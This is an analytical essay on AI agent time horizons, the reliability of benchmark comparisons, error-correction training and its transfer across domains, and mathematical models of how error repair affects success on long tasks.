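*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, July 2025) used existing benchmarks to compare domains. The best models of the time had time horizons of about an hour or more on many tests of coding, mathematics and science, but only about two minutes on tests of operating a computer through its screen. Improvement was also much slower for self-driving cars than for competition mathematics.

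Those figures are now out of date. The best desktop agent that Hu and colleagues tested in 2026 completed 85% of the study's long tasks. Even at the time, a two-minute horizon was poor evidence about whether agents could recover from errors on a desktop, because clumsy clicking alone could have kept it that short.

Comparing horizons across domains also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian report that this holds well for METR's software tasks, but they cite METR's finding that the link was weak for questions about videos. That is plausible, because a long film takes longer to watch even if the question about it is easy. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a weak link across a broad range of economically useful tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculates horizons for a collection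 of mathematical programming puzzles and treats these horizons as summaries of that benchmark, not as fixed properties of the model.

### How agents do on OpenAI's own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from November, reports that agents given tasks by the company's researchers completed 46% of those that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of tasks involving complex inference code, the software that runs a model after training.

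Agents did best at checking training runs, which consists largely of noticing when something has gone wrong. This is slight evidence against the idea that noticing is their main weakness. But training runs have known warning signs, and the agent has no earlier decision of its own to reconsider. Language models and people both find errors more readily in work they believe is someone else's.

The overall rate suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours on OpenAI's work, about a tenth of the 27 hours on METR's new tasks. The gap seems even larger at 80% success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that agents reach this rate only on real tasks that take humans about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. It calculates that the horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

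Naam estimated the benchmark horizons in this comparison by converting scores on another capability index, rather than taking them directly from METR. Horizons at 80% are also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, such as those with incomplete instructions. If 15% of tasks at every length were impossible, the 50% horizon of the model with the four-hour horizon would fall to about two hours and 40 minutes, but its 80% horizon would fall from 48 minutes to ten minutes. Real work probably contains more such tasks than a benchmark whose designers have checked every item, so some of the gap Naam found may reflect impossible tasks rather than agents' abilities.

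OpenAI's figures also depend on which tasks researchers delegate. In an earlier post, from September, OpenAI reported that researchers' use of agents to monitor runs had grown notably between January and August. If agents are good at monitoring, this growth will raise their overall success rate even if they don't improve at any task. But a change in the mix of tasks is unlikely to explain all of the rise since March. Suppose researchers delegated only complex inference code, with a constant success rate of 25%, and checks on training runs, with a constant rate of 79%. To lift the overall rate from 25% to 46%, checks would have to grow from none of the work to almost two fifths of it. Researchers may also delegate harder tasks of the same length as they come to trust agents more, which would hide some progress.

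OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether tasks had succeeded, and the September figures leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably favours work with a clear right answer. In the six months before that post, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. In some of those cases, the person must have noticed an error that the agent missed, but people also step in because they have changed their minds about what they want.

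### From no successes to success in every run

Averages over many tasks can rise steadily while results on one task change abruptly. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks and defence. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both compromised it in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

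The Institute had hardened the network and not deliberately planted a way in. But it tested the models with their safeguards off and nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. So the result doesn't show that they would succeed against a company whose staff are watching for attacks. The comparison between generations is fair only if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access.

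Progress on easier networks had also been fast. No model had beaten the Institute's small, weakly defended test network until April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview did.

### Why steady gains can look sudden

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score models. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right half the time. If its chances for each digit are independent, it gets the whole answer right only 3% of the time. At 70% per digit it gets 17% of answers right, and at 90% it gets 59%. Accuracy per digit rises by 20 points at each step, but accuracy on whole answers rises by 14 points and then by 42, so someone who marks only whole answers will see a sudden jump.

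In arithmetic tests of GPT-3 models of different sizes, ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models when only fully correct answers counted, but it grew smoothly with size when nearly correct answers got some credit. With more test questions, even small models that had appeared to score zero were occasionally right.

The Institute's result is also pass or fail. If breaking into the network took 30 independent stages, a model with a 90% chance of passing each one would succeed in 4% of runs, so a small number of attempts could easily include no successes. A model with a 99.9% chance at each stage would succeed in 97% of runs, but its failure rate per stage would be a hundred times lower. Pass/fail scoring can hide progress towards success, but going from almost no successes to almost no failures still takes a large improvement.

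The stages may also differ in difficulty. Both successful models did original security research during the test. If one obstacle required a discovery that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't make, that model would have stopped there on every attempt. Scoring how far each model got would help distinguish a single obstacle like this from gradual improvement across all the stages.

METR's data suggest that all-or-nothing results on single tasks are common. Nguyen and Fithian found that when the same AI attempted the same task repeatedly, every attempt had the same outcome in 83% of cases. The figure would be only about 60% if the attempts were independent and had the chance of success that the usual curve predicts. So a 50% success rate on four-hour tasks partly reflects a mixture of tasks that the AI nearly always completes and tasks that it nearly always fails. As models improve, individual tasks can flip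 from failure to success one after another while the average over 228 tasks rises smoothly. The Institute's network is a single task, so its result shows only one flip.

The time-horizon scale can create apparent jumps in AI ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty based on which AIs could complete it, then compared that difficulty with the time people needed. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range but hardly changed between two and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

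Suppose each doubling of task length adds one point of difficulty, except that the four doublings between two and 32 minutes add only 0.2 points each. A model series that gains one point of ability every four months will take four months to go from one minute to two, just over three months to go from two to 32, and another four months to reach 64. A chart of its horizon will show a sharp spurt between two and 32 minutes, even though the models' ability improved at a constant rate.

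Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted their estimates of the AIs' ability without converting them into task lengths, the plot looked almost identical to METR's chart after rescaling. They are partly concerned about what will happen when METR adds tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours. If difficulty again rises little with length among those tasks, horizons will jump without any unusual gain in ability. If it rises steeply, progress will appear to stall.

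## Whether training in error correction carries over

Most of the evidence that AI agents are improving comes from software. Those gains are more likely to extend to other kinds of work if learning to correct mistakes in one domain makes an agent better at correcting them in others. In people, practice on one mental task helps with similar tasks and hardly at all with different ones. Transfer has been somewhat wider in language models. For example, training on examples from other subjects has helped them in mathematics. But the training may mostly give them a habit of checking their work, which helps only where they already know enough to fix the errors they find.

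### What a training study can establish

Two skills may be correlated across models only because larger models are better at both. A training study rules out this explanation by testing the same model before and after training, since its size doesn't change. Researchers who study people guard against similar confounds by randomly assigning volunteers to the training or to a control group.

The significance of transfer also depends on how different the two tasks are. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, distinguish near transfer, where a skill carries over to a closely related domain, as when algebra helps with geometry, from far transfer, where the domains are only loosely related, as if algebra helped with Chinese. If noticing errors and replanning is a single capacity, training that improves it should produce far transfer. Near transfer could occur whether or not there is a single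 capacity.

Researchers measure transfer as an effect size, the difference between the trained and control groups' average scores in standard deviations. At an effect size of 0.2, the average trained person outscores about 58% of the control group, and at 0.8, about 79%. People who have just finished weeks of training may score higher partly because they expect to do better and try harder on the final test. An active control group spends the same time on another activity, which makes its expectations more similar to the trained group's.

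### Practice on memory and attention tasks

Gains from practising memory tasks shrink quickly as the test becomes less like the training. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes a meta-analysis of 87 studies of working-memory training. The effect size was about 0.8 on tasks nearly identical to the practised ones, 0.3 on other tests of working memory, and less than 0.1 on tests of reasoning, reading and arithmetic.

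Gobet and Sala combined 14 meta-analyses with 21,968 participants, covering memory training, video games, music, chess and exercise games. The average effect size for far transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike the trained ones, was 0.12. It fell to 0.00 when they counted only studies with active control groups and corrected for publication bias. The corrected average for each type of training was between −0.03 and 0.02, although the chess average came from only three samples.

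Training executive functions directly doesn't seem to improve much beyond the trained skill. *Metacognition* cites a meta-analysis in which children who practised one executive function improved at that function but not at others. In *Evaluating the effects of inhibitory control training as a universal prevention strategy*, children practised a go/no-go task that adjusted to their performance. They made fewer wrong responses with practice, but they didn't improve on an ordinary go/no-go task or on tests of switching or updating.

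Some results conflict with the corrected averages but are less convincing. *Cognitive Training During Midlife* reports an effect of 0.84 on tests of executive function unlike the training. However, the studies it covers compared training with either no training or a non-cognitive activity, and their results varied widely. The effect was also larger on dissimilar tests than on similar ones, the reverse of what an improved ability would normally produce.

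These results are evidence against a general ability that improves with a few hours of practice. But an ability could be general and still hard to change, and the memory training often lasted only 10 to 12 hours. The programmes also didn't teach people to recover from errors.

### Learning by making mistakes

Error management training tries to teach error correction. Learners get basic information about a new computer program, for example, and then attempt difficult tasks without step-by-step instructions. The trainer tells them to expect errors and repeats slogans such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (Keith and Frese, 2008) combined 24 studies, with 2,183 participants in all, that compared this method with others that don't encourage errors.

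| Comparison | Effect size |
|---|---|
| All studies | 0.44 |
| Tests given after training had ended | 0.56 |
| Test tasks similar to the practice tasks | 0.20 |
| Test tasks that needed new solutions | 0.80 |
| Against free exploration without encouragement of errors | 0.19 |

The advantage was largest when learners had to work out something new, which is close to replanning. In an earlier experiment, Keith and Frese found that the training led people to control their frustration and to plan, monitor and evaluate their progress. These habits could help in almost any task.

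The studies don't show that training in error correction carries over to other domains. Eighteen taught software, three taught database searching and three used a decision-making task on a computer. The final tests applied the skill that learners had just practised, so even tasks that needed a new solution were in the same domain. The size of the benefit also depends on the comparison group, because step-by-step instruction gives learners little chance to explore. Encouraging errors had only a small advantage over letting learners explore freely.

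The benefit also appears outside software. *Error Management Training and Adaptive Expertise in Learning Computed Tomography Interpretation* describes a randomised trial with people learning to read CT scans. On unfamiliar kinds of case, they scored an average of 60.6% after a difficult version of error management training and 40.9% after training designed to avoid errors. An easier version of error management training produced 45.2%, which wasn't reliably better than avoiding errors, so encouragement alone was not enough. These learners, too, stayed within one field, and the trial didn't test whether they became better at noticing errors elsewhere, such as in a holiday plan or a spreadsheet.

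### Training people to judge their own answers

An experiment on confidence tested transfer between domains more directly. Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, had 61 people judge which of two images was brighter and rate their confidence from 1 to 4. Over eight sessions, 29 of them earned points for ratings that matched their accuracy, and the other 32 earned points for their performance on the images. The software adjusted the difficulty to keep accuracy at about 75%. The score for each confidence rating was

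score = 1 − (*a* − *p*)²

where *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *p* is the chance of being right that the rating stands for. The four ratings stood for chances of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1.

The group that received feedback on its confidence improved its scores, and it improved about as much on a memory task it hadn't practised. Carpenter and colleagues concluded that people have a general ability to judge their own answers and that training can improve it.

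But people can raise this score without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Someone who is right 75% of the time averages 0.64 if they always give a rating of 2, and 0.81 if they always give a 3. Confidence rose in the first training session, so part of what carried over to memory may have been a tendency to give higher ratings. Metacognitive efficiency, a measure that adjusts for accuracy and general confidence, also rose in the trained group, but the evidence was too weak to show whether that gain carried over to memory.

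Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, identified two other possible causes of the gain. Participants earned no points for good ratings in the session before training. The meaning of the scale also changed, because people would naturally take "very low confidence" to mean a guess, but the scoring in training treated it as certainty of being wrong. When they reanalysed the data, they found that efficiency had risen abruptly at the start of training, and that the trained group gained no more than the control group after that.

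They then repeated the training with the same rewards and scale throughout. The results were about six times as likely if training had no effect on efficiency as if it had one, which is only moderate evidence of no effect. The new experiment had only 18 people, and the researchers compared them with the control group from 2019 instead of a new one.

Other kinds of training may still work. In *Impact of Cognitive Training on Metacognitive Abilities*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues combined 46 articles and found an average effect of 0.62 on metacognitive efficiency. They tested whether training improves people's judgement of their own performance, but didn't compare the trained domain with others. Nobody has yet shown convincingly that training people to catch their errors in one domain makes them better at catching them in another.

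### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Developers can teach a language model to correct itself by rewarding successful corrections. But if the model answers twice and is rewarded only when the second answer is right, it can learn to give its best answer first and then repeat it. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues tried to prevent this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Their method, SCoRe, starts by training the second answer while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written. It then rewards both answers, with a bonus for changing a wrong answer to a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

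They applied SCoRe to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| Second answer right | 41.4% | 64.4% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 15.8% | 1.4% |

Before training, the model's second attempts made its answers worse overall, as Huang and colleagues had found with other models. After training, second attempts improved its answers, mainly because the model had almost stopped changing right answers to wrong ones. It corrected only slightly more wrong answers than before.

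Kumar and colleagues trained a different model on programming problems, and it also got better at revising its answers to new ones. They trained and tested each model in only one domain, so the results don't show whether training a model to correct its mathematics would also help it correct its code.

### Learning from examples of correction

A model can also learn by imitating examples, a process called fine-tuning. Tsui counted words that signal self-correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in these examples. In several common fine-tuning collections, the typical example contained none. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other.

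To test whether this difference matters, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on 5,306 examples from one of those two collections. This cut its blind spot, the tendency to miss errors in its own text that it would correct in a user's, by 76.0%. The tests used the same three sets of planted errors as the earlier experiments. The table shows how often the model reached the right answer:

| Problems | Own errors, before | Own errors, after | User's errors, before | User's errors, after |
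|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 14% | 62% | 80% | 68% |
| School maths | 2% | 36% | 65% | 56% |
| Harder maths | 2% | 23% | 18% | 30% |

More than 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, because a length limit excluded most of the mathematical ones. The model therefore learned to correct errors in mathematics mostly from examples in other subjects. Tsui concludes that the examples taught a general pattern of behaviour rather than knowledge of a particular domain.

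This is the clearest case of transfer between subjects, but it comes from one small model. On two of the three sets, the blind spot shrank partly because the model got worse at correcting users' errors. On trivial questions, the reported blind spot after training was 9%, but it would have been 22% if the model had still corrected users' errors as often as before. As with "Wait", the tests can't show whether the model also began to doubt its right answers.

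More training doesn't reduce the blind spot equally on all questions. DeepSeek trained another version of the same small model on 600,000 reasoning examples. Its blind spot almost disappeared on harder maths, but on trivial questions it was still 49%, much larger than in the model trained on 5,306 examples.

### From one kind of task to another

Whether training on mathematics improves a model's other work seems to depend on how the model is trained. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues compared more than 20 reasoning models. Most that had improved in mathematics gained little in other domains. The researchers then trained copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning generally helped in other domains too, while imitating worked solutions often made the model worse at tasks that needed little reasoning.

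One likely reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already produces, whereas imitation trains it to produce someone else's. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal activity less. Part of its advantage may therefore come from damaging the model less rather than from teaching it a more general skill. This may also help explain why Tsui's model got better at correcting its own errors but worse at correcting some users' errors. Neither result shows how well a model trained on mathematics would recover from a failed step as an agent.

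In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues tested whether training still helps when the rules change. They trained a model to navigate streets using directions such as "north", then tested it with directions such as "left". With the new directions, reinforcement learning raised the share of steps the model got right from 81% to 92%. Training by imitation lowered it to 1%, because the model kept giving directions in the old form.

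Researchers varied how much practice a model had at correcting itself in a card game. The model had to combine four cards by arithmetic to make 24, and a checker told it when an answer was wrong. Its success rate under new rules for the face cards rose by six percentage points when training allowed up to ten attempts per problem, but by only half a point when training allowed one. Practice at correction seems to have helped the model adapt, although the extra attempts also used more computing power. However, the checker detected the errors for the model, and the new rules changed only part of a familiar game.

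An agent that learned from code to notice more errors could still click in the wrong place when it tried to fix them on a real computer. This problem seems to have limited GPT 5.1's performance in Bu and colleagues' desktop tests.

Long tasks also make recovery harder to reward, because a single score after 300 steps doesn't show which step rescued the task. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that developers increasingly score individual steps for this reason. It warns that the scores used in training and in testing may share assumptions about what counts as progress. An agent could then do well in several environments by satisfying those assumptions, without getting better at recovery.

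### A new skill or a habit of checking

Training could improve error correction in several domains by teaching a new general skill. It could also teach a model to check its work more often, so that it uses knowledge it already had. Adding "Wait" to a model's text has a similar effect without training.

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that a model's existing habits affect how much it gains from reinforcement learning. The researchers gave two small models the same training on a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. Qwen-2.5-3B, which already checked its steps and backtracked before the training, reached about 60% accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B reached about 30%. When the researchers first showed Llama examples of checking and backtracking, it improved as much as Qwen. Examples that ended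 in wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones, so the benefit probably didn't come from learning better arithmetic.

Reinforcement learning may therefore work best when a model already checks its work occasionally, because training can only reward what the model does. But the experiment trained and tested the models on the same game, so it doesn't show whether the habits carry over to other tasks.

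Tsui's figures allow a rough test of the two explanations. The share of users' errors that a model corrected before training indicates how many errors it already knew how to fix. If training only taught it to check, the share of its own errors that it corrects should rise towards that level but not far beyond it. After fine-tuning, the model corrected 62% of its own errors on trivial questions, compared with 80% of users' errors before training. On school maths, the figures were 36% and 65%. A habit of checking could explain both gains. On harder maths, the model corrected 23% of its own errors, slightly above the earlier 18% for users' errors, so it may also have learned to work through problems more effectively.

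Results on two kinds of puzzle were similar when a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, was compared with the version of it that DeepSeek trained on its 600,000 examples. When the task was to keep track of swapped objects, success after an error in the model's own text rose from 13% to 95%. The original model had already reached 93% when the error was the user's, so more willingness to check its own text explains nearly all of the gain. When the task was to work out an order from clues, success after the model's own errors rose from 37% to 69%, the same as the original model's success after users' errors. But success after users' errors also rose, to 91%. More willingness to check its own text can't easily explain that gain, so the training probably improved the model's reasoning as well.

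A habit of checking could still help in many domains, because models often fail to use what they have learned. The benefit would vary with what they have learned, and checking could do harm where their answers are usually right. SCoRe's results suggest that training taught the model something about when to revise, within mathematics. If training had only made the model more likely to change its answers, it should have changed more right answers to wrong ones, but it did so far less often.

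We don't know whether that judgement carries over. To find out, researchers could train a model to correct code, then give it web tasks, some with planted errors and some without. They could compare it with a copy that lacks this training but is reminded to check its work after every step. If both copies did equally well, the training probably taught little more than checking. If the trained copy fixed more errors and left more correct work alone, it would have learned a skill that works outside code.

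## How recovery from errors affects success on long tasks

Even a small improvement in repairing errors can let an agent finish much longer tasks. By simple arithmetic, an agent that repairs 99% of its errors can do tasks about ten times as long as one that repairs 90%. Success can jump like this whether noticing errors and replanning are one capacity or several, so knowing which is true wouldn't by itself show whether progress will be sudden. The arithmetic assumes that errors don't cause further errors and that checking never spoils correct work, but neither assumption fully holds for language models.

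### Errors, repairs and task length

Suppose each step of a task goes wrong with chance *e*. The agent repairs a share *r* of its errors at no cost, and any error it doesn't repair ends the task. Each step then ends the task with chance *e*(1 − *r*), so over *n* steps

chance of success = (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

The length of task that the agent completes half the time is roughly 0.69 / (*e*(1 − *r*)) steps. If 5% of steps go wrong, the exact figures are:

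| Share of errors repaired (*r*) | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 138 |
| 0.99 | 1,386 |

For an agent that errs on 5% of steps, repairing half the errors instead of none adds only about 14 steps to the task length it can complete half the time, while raising the repair rate from 90% to 99% adds about 1,250. The length depends on the share of errors left unrepaired, which falls by half in the first case and by nine tenths in the second. Making fewer errors works just as well. An agent that errs on 0.5% of steps and repairs nothing reaches 138 steps, the same as one that errs on 5% and repairs 90% of its errors.

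*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the version of this formula that assumes no repairs to explain how progress on short tests can appear to slow while the length of task that models can finish keeps growing exponentially. Agents repair some of their errors, as *When to Intervene?* shows, so at a given error rate they can finish longer tasks than that version implies.

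Repairs also take time. If each repair takes two extra steps, and those steps can also go wrong, the agent that repairs 90% of its errors completes about 126 steps of the original task instead of 138.

### Improving one stage at a time

If a repair requires detection, localisation and correction, then

*r* = detection × localisation × correction

where each stage counts only the errors that got through the stage before. An agent that manages each stage 90% of the time repairs only 73% of its errors and completes 51 steps half the time. Raising all three stages to 99% lifts that to 466 steps.

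If one capacity governs all three stages, a single advance could produce the whole gain, from 51 steps to 466. If the stages are separate and developers improve them one at a time, the length rises from 51 steps to 70, then 117, then 466. The last improvement adds far more steps than the first two combined, although it is no larger than either of them. Perfect detection, with no improvement in the other stages, would bring the agent only to 73 steps.

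The formula is too strict for an agent that can simply rerun the whole job, because weak localisation would hold it back less.

### One weak domain

Suppose an agent has to set up an online shop, which takes 50 steps each of programming, web research, spreadsheet work and email. It errs on 5% of steps, and any error it doesn't repair makes the whole job fail. If it repairs 95% of its errors in all four domains, it finishes the job 61% of the time. If it repairs only half of its email errors but still 95% of the others, it finishes 19% of the time.

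Now suppose it starts at 50% everywhere, and developers raise one domain after another to 95%:

| Domains raised to 95% | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6% |
| One | 2% |
| Two | 6% |
| Three | 19% |
| All four | 61% |

Each improvement roughly triples the chance of success, but the first adds less than two percentage points and the last adds 41. Success can therefore jump when developers fix the last weak domain, even if the capacities are separate.

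Even a single capacity can produce a gradual rise in success. If one recovery rate applies in all four domains and climbs from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% in successive models, success rises from 0.6% to 2%, 5%, 13%, 37% and 61%. If a single training run raised the rate from 50% to 95%, success would jump much more than it would from repairing one domain. To predict how sudden progress will be, a forecaster needs to know how fast recovery improves and how many weak domains remain, as well as how many capacities there are.

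### When errors pile up

All the jumps so far come from smooth curves that happen to be steep. A true threshold can appear when unrepaired errors don't end the task but wait for attention, like bugs in a large program. Suppose errors arrive at an average rate of λ a day, and the agent repairs them one at a time at an average rate of μ a day whenever any are waiting. If both happen at random, queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives

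average backlog = λ / (μ − λ)

provided that μ is greater than λ. With four new errors a day, an agent that can repair five has an average backlog of four. At 4.4 repairs a day the average is ten, and at 4.1 it is 40. At four or fewer, the backlog has no stable average and grows without limit. A small gain in repair speed can thus decide whether a project is sustainable at all.

Even this change may not look sudden. An agent that repairs 3.9 errors a day falls behind by only about one error every ten days, so over a few weeks its project would look much like that of an agent just above the threshold. Careless repairs also raise the threshold. If every fifth repair breaks something else, an agent that makes five repairs a day removes a net four errors and can't keep up.

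If the capacities are separate, each domain has its own threshold, and repairing code quickly won't clear a backlog of wrong invoices. Groups of models may have another kind of threshold. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief*, finds that delays in checking can make the beliefs of interacting models unstable. The effect disappeared in grounded factual tasks, where models that reached the correct answer kept it.

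### Is the chance of failure constant?

The simplest model assumes that an agent's hazard rate, its chance of failing in the next minute of work given success so far, is constant. Time is measured by how long a person would need. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 50% becomes 25%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that METR's results on 170 tasks roughly fit this pattern. A constant hazard rate gives an agent a half-life, like a radioactive atom, equal to its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon should then be 0.32 times as long. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which is within the margin of error.

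The formula gives a constant hazard rate at any level of recovery, so the fit doesn't support Ord's reading of it as indirect evidence that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. An agent that errs on 5% of steps and repairs 90% of its errors has the same success rates as one that errs on 0.5% and repairs none, and we could distinguish them only by examining logs of their work.

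People's success rate fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard rate predicts. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they would have completed about 6% of the tasks that took 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the figures mix people of different ability.

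Hamilton (2026) then refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change during a task. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

0.5 to the power (*t* / *T*)ᵏ

A value of *k* below 1 means that the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model, and lower still for people. Ord accepted the correction in February 2026, writing as Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The difference is large for tasks far from the 50% horizon:

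| | Task one eighth as long as the horizon | Task eight times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate (*k* = 1) | 92% | 0.4% |
| Typical agent (*k* = 0.6) | 82% | 9% |
| People (*k* = 0.37) | 73% | 22% |

Hamilton suggests that agents succeed by overcoming problems as they go and that people are better at this. But the same curve can arise without any such ability. Suppose half of a group of people have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have one of eight hours. The group will succeed on 50% of 90-minute tasks and 18% of 12-hour tasks, even though each person's hazard rate stays constant. A mixture of easy and hard tasks has the same effect on a single agent's results, and Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest that METR's task set is such a mixture.

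One way to find out would be to divide a task among fresh copies of an agent. *On economics of A(S)I agents* argues against this because each copy starts again at the high initial hazard rate. With *k* at 0.6, if one agent would finish a task 50% of the time, four copies that each do a quarter of it would finish it 30% of the time. If the low *k* comes only from mixing easy and hard tasks, dividing the work should make no difference, apart from what the copies lose in the handover.

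METR's data aren't enough to determine the shape of the curve. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the Weibull curve and METR's usual curve predict results on unseen tasks about equally well. A version of the usual curve that fell equally steeply for every model did best, which suggests that newer models mostly fail less often at every length. But Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the usual curve does. Measuring that horizon directly would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, according to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026).

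### Errors that cause more errors

In the simple model, a repaired error is also assumed to have no effect on later steps. Sinha and colleagues tested whether past errors make new ones more likely. They gave AI models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

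Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a record that contained a chosen share of errors. Models were less accurate on turn 100 when the record contained more errors. Larger models handled long, error-free records better, but a record full of errors still made them less accurate. The researchers suggest that models trained to continue a text in the most likely way will continue a text full of errors with more errors.

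Even a mild effect of this kind can considerably shorten the tasks an agent can complete. The agent that errs on 5% of steps and repairs 90% of its errors has a 50% chance of completing a 138-step task. If every error in its record, repaired or not, added one percentage point to its later error rate, it would have the same chance of completing a task of about 90 steps.

Reasoning models seem largely to avoid the problem. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate on turn 100 when all the earlier answers in their history were wrong as when all were right. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, so they may have avoided the effect of the errors by ignoring them. That works when each turn supplies a new number to add and the score doesn't depend on whether the earlier total was right, but an agent repairing a database has to look at what it did before.

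### Repairs that do damage

As Huang and colleagues found, checking can also spoil work that was right. If it spoils a share *s* of correct steps, the chance that a step ends the task becomes

*e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)*s*

When *e* is 5%, *r* is 90% and *s* is 1%, the agent has a 50% chance of completing 47 steps, compared with 138 steps if *s* were zero. Even if it repaired every error, an *s* of 1% would limit it to a 50% chance of completing 73 steps.

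Checking helps only if *r* / *s* is greater than (1 − *e*) / *e*, where *e* is the model's error rate, *r* is the share of wrong answers it corrects, and *s* is the share of right answers it spoils. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that this requirement rises quickly as accuracy improves. A model that is right 75% of the time must correct wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it spoils right ones, and a model that is right 95% of the time must do so at more than 19 times the rate.

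Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), use the same rule to decide when a model should stop revising. They treat the model as both the controller and the thing it controls. In their tests on mathematics and reasoning questions, repeated revision raised the accuracy of o3-mini by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.6, and left o4-mini's unchanged. These three models changed fewer than 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones. The other models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy.

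Prompting GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer first cut the share of right answers it changed to wrong ones from 2% to zero, and turned a 6.2-point loss into a 0.2-point gain. Liu and Meng suggest that prompts can prevent such changes, but that models probably need training to correct more of their errors. If so, leaving correct work alone and fixing mistakes are partly separate skills, and an agent needs both for long tasks.

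Accuracy still has a limit when a model checks its work repeatedly. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if each round fixes a share *f* of wrong answers and makes a share *s* of right ones wrong, accuracy settles at *f* / (*f* + *s*), regardless of where it started. If *f* is 20% and *s* is 1%, accuracy settles at about 95%, so a model that began at 99% would get worse. These rates may also change as checking continues. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models become less able to recognise the right answers still under review, although their corrections helped overall.

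The rates also depend on what the model is shown, so even within arithmetic a model doesn't have one fixed value of *r*. When Reitich showed Llama 3.2 worked solutions by Mistral, another model, Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers in arithmetic but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones. When shown Llama's solutions, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed only ten of its 173 right answers to wrong ones.

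### Could time horizons grow faster than exponentially?

Some forecasters expect each doubling of the time horizon to come more quickly than the last, partly because of error recovery. In the simple model, if *r* rises by ten percentage points a year from 50%, the task length completed half the time rises from 27 steps to 34, 46, 69 and 138, then becomes infinite in the fifth year, when *r* reaches 100%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that an AI that keeps noticing and repairing its mistakes can work indefinitely, so beyond some point each doubling is easier than the last.

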